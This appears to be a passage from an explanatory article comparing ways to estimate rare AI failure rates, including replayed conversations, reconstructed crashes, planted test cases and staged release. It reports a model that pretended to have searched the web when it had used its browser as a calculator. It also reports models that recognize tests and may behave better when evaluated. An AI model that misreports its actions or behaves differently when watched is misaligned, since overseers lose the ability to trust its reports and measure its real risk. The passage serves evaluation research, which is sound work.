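Angell and colleagues used importance sampling to measure each query's risk and reported accurate forecasts of the worst case on new queries. But they used 30% of a set of 7,725 queries to forecast the other 70%, a group only 2.3 times as large. Many queries were also rewordings of one another, and versions of the same query could appear in both groups.

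### Replaying real conversations

An evaluator can make a test more realistic by building it from records of past use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real ChatGPT conversations, removed identifying details, and had an unreleased OpenAI model write the next response. They used these responses to forecast how often 20 kinds of misbehavior would occur, then compared the forecasts with what they measured in real use after release.

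Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the actual rates. When a kind of misbehavior became at least 1.5 times more or less common, the forecasts were right about the direction 84% of the time. But for GPT-5.4, assuming that rates would stay the same as the previous model's was at least as accurate overall. The largest error was for a behavior in which the model used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They traced most of their largest errors to differences between the test software and the live service.

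Replay still relies on counting failures, so replaying one million conversations would probably miss a catastrophe that happens once in 10 million. Williams and colleagues suggest replaying risky conversations more often and correcting for the oversampling afterwards, which is another use of importance sampling.

### Reconstructing fatal crashes

Waymo tested its driving system on past fatal crashes rather than ordinary driving. For *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes* (2021), it reconstructed 72 fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, between 2008 and 2017, and replaced one of the vehicles with a simulated Waymo. In 52 simulations, the Waymo replaced the driver who started the crash, and it avoided all 52 crashes. In another 39, it replaced the driver who had to respond. It avoided 32 of those crashes and made 4 less severe. It made no difference in the other 3,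 where another vehicle hit it from behind.

This design needs no waiting, because the rare events have already happened. But people had all the crashes in the sample, so it can't show what new crashes an AI driver would cause. If h is the human rate of fatal crashes, a is the share that the AI avoids, and c is the rate of new ones, then

AI rate = h × (1 − a) + c

A car that avoids 90% of human crashes would still have 10% more crashes than human drivers if it also caused new ones as often as humans crash. Replaying human crashes can estimate the share the car would avoid, but the rate of new crashes has to come from driving or another kind of test. Replay also relies on guesses about how the other people involved would have reacted to a different driver.

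The drivers who crashed are a weak benchmark for the simulated car, since every one of them was in a fatal crash. In a 2022 follow-up, Waymo added a model of a human driver who is never impaired and always watches the danger. In the role of the responding driver, this model prevented 62.5% of the crashes and reduced the estimated risk of serious injury by 84%. Waymo's system prevented 75% and reduced the risk by 93%. Waymo's system still did better, but by a much smaller margin than a comparison with the original drivers suggests.

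### Planting test cases in live work

Airport screeners rarely see a real bomb, so their record of finding bombs provides almost no evidence of how well they detect them. Airports test them by inserting false images of weapons into the X-ray scans of real bags. The screener doesn't know which bags are tests, and the software reveals the false image afterwards. An airport can give an AI system the same scans and score it the same way.

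The design separates how often danger occurs from how often the checker misses it:

rate of missed threats = rate of threats × share of threats missed

If a screener misses 100 of 1,000 planted threats, the miss rate is 10%, give or take about 2 percentage points. If one bag in 10 million contains a real threat, one threat gets through per 100 million bags. Measuring that rate of missed threats per bag directly, to within 10%, would take 10 billion bags. The planted threats measure only the miss rate, so the rate of real threats has to be estimated from other evidence.

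People also become more alert when threats are common. *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) found that volunteers missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. A test with many planted threats can therefore make human screeners look better than they would be in ordinary work. An image classifier with fixed settings isn't affected in this way, so the test could bias the comparison against the AI. Planting threats at a realistic rate avoids this bias but makes the test slower.

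Planted test cases could suit many kinds of office work. A company could add false invoices to the payments that an AI agent and its human colleagues process, and block the payment if either approves one. It could also plant errors in the AI's work to see how many a human reviewer catches. However, planted cases measure only the dangers that someone has thought of, and they measure very little if they are easy to recognize as fakes.

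### Staged release

After testing, a company can release a system to a small share of its users and expand only while the results stay acceptable. Suppose an AI agent causes a catastrophe once in 50,000 tasks on average. The company plans stages of 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and 1 million tasks, and will withdraw the agent after any catastrophe. The agent has an 80% chance of getting through the first two stages, but only a 14% chance of then getting through the third. If the company can stop the agent immediately, it suffers at most one catastrophe, whereas letting the agent complete all 1,111,000 tasks would cause about 22.

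This limits the damage from a bad system but does little to show that a good one is safe enough. If all four stages pass without a catastrophe, the rule of three gives an upper limit on the catastrophe rate of about one in 370,000.

For failures that are serious but recoverable, stopping at the first one may be too strict. The statistician Abraham Wald's sequential test gives a more flexible rule. Suppose a rate of one in 100,000 is acceptable and one in 10,000 is not. After n tasks and k failures, the evidence that the rate is unacceptable is

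score = k × ln(10) − n × (0.0001 − 0.00001)

The company stops the release if the score rises above 2.94 and approves the system if it falls below −2.94, where 2.94 is the natural logarithm of 19. With these limits, the chances of wrongly stopping the release and of wrongly approving the system are about 5% each. About 33,000 tasks without a failure are enough for approval, and two failures within the first 18,000 tasks are enough to stop the release.

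The company has to set the rule in advance because managers under pressure to release can find a reason why the latest failure shouldn't count. Repeated checking also raises the chance of a false alarm, even when everyone is honest. If an analyst applies an ordinary 5% test at five evenly spaced points, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 14%.

Some dangers appear only at full scale. A trial of ten Waymos could not have shown that hundreds of cars would overwhelm the remote staff during a power outage. The system may also change between stages. Pan and colleagues recommend treating every change an AI system makes to itself as a repair that requires fresh testing. Under that rule, an agent that keeps learning may never accumulate a long record.

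Employers already use staged release with people, as when a new surgeon operates under supervision before working alone. The same stages and stopping rule could apply to AI systems and human workers, although a single surgeon works too slowly to reach the larger numbers of cases.

### Unrealistic simulators and changing use

Simulation can make a test larger without making it more realistic. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes how the bank Nubank uses simulated customers to screen its AI service agents. The simulation can run 100 conversations in under ten minutes and has caught failed requests to other software. But any tool that would change an account returns a made-up response, so delays, lasting changes and side effects remain untested. Nubank therefore still evaluates its agents with real customers before deciding whether to deploy them.

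Giving an unreleased agent real tools would make the test more realistic, but the agent could then cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. To avoid this, Williams and colleagues had another language model imitate the tools. They then gave a second model pairs of records, one real and one simulated, and asked it to pick the real one. It picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the imitator had only limited information. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, when the imitator also had the original conversation, a copy of the relevant code, past tool responses and read-only access to some services. This shows that the simulation looks realistic to a language model, but not that rare failures are as common in it as they are with real tools.

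The way people use a system can also change after testing. Angell and colleagues found that harmless rewordings of a query could change the probability of a bad answer by several orders of magnitude. Williams and colleagues repeated their forecasts with public conversations from 2023 and 2024, and the average error grew from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. Those were ordinary conversations, and a new ability could change people's requests much more. Correcting for sampling cannot account for types of request that are missing from the data.

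### Models that recognize a test

A model that can tell when it is being tested may behave better during the test than afterwards. If a model recognized 99% of test cases and never misbehaved in those, the measured failure rate would be a hundredth of the true one. A larger test would reduce the random error in that measurement but not correct the underestimate.

AI models can recognize when they are being tested. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify records of its own behavior, and it labeled 98.9% to 100% of those from traditional tests as tests, compared with about 5% of those from real conversations. In tests designed to reveal misaligned behavior, the model's written reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 1.2% to 26.8% of cases, compared with 0.018% in real use. Replayed conversations were much harder to recognize as tests. On every measure, their rates were within a factor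 of 2.6 of those for real use.

These figures show that models can recognize tests, but they don't measure how much this changes the rate of rare failures. They also depend partly on models writing down their reasoning honestly. People also behave differently when observed, so a human baseline from a simulator or a supervised trial may be too favorable as well. Planted cases reduce this problem for both models and people, provided that neither can tell the cases from real work.

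### The designs compared

The rates in the table come from the studies and examples above, and most of the rates for language models come from small models or narrow behaviors.

| Design | Rates it can reach | Main assumption | Can it measure people? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling | one in a billion, on small language models | the altered test covers every important way of failing | only through a model of human behavior |
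| Multilevel splitting | one in 100,000 to one in a billion, on small language models | a score shows when a run is getting closer to failure | only through a model of human behavior |
| Adaptive stress testing | none; it finds likely failures | the search looks in the right places | only through a model of human behavior |
| Extrapolation from near misses | crash rates, from weeks of observation | crashes are extreme versions of near misses | yes |
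| Forecasts from the riskiest queries | up to about 1,000 times rarer than the test set can show | real queries resemble test queries, and the tail stays straight | no; nobody can answer the same question thousands of times afresh |
| Replayed conversations | about one in 100,000 | past use resembles future use | yes, if people answer the same cases |
| Reconstructed crashes | none; it gives the share of past crashes avoided | the reconstruction is accurate, and new kinds of crash are counted elsewhere | yes, through a model of an attentive driver |
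| Planted test cases | very low, if the rate of real threats is known | planted cases look like real ones | yes |
| Staged release | about one in 370,000 after 1.1 million clean tasks | early stages resemble full use, and the system stays the same | yes, but slowly |
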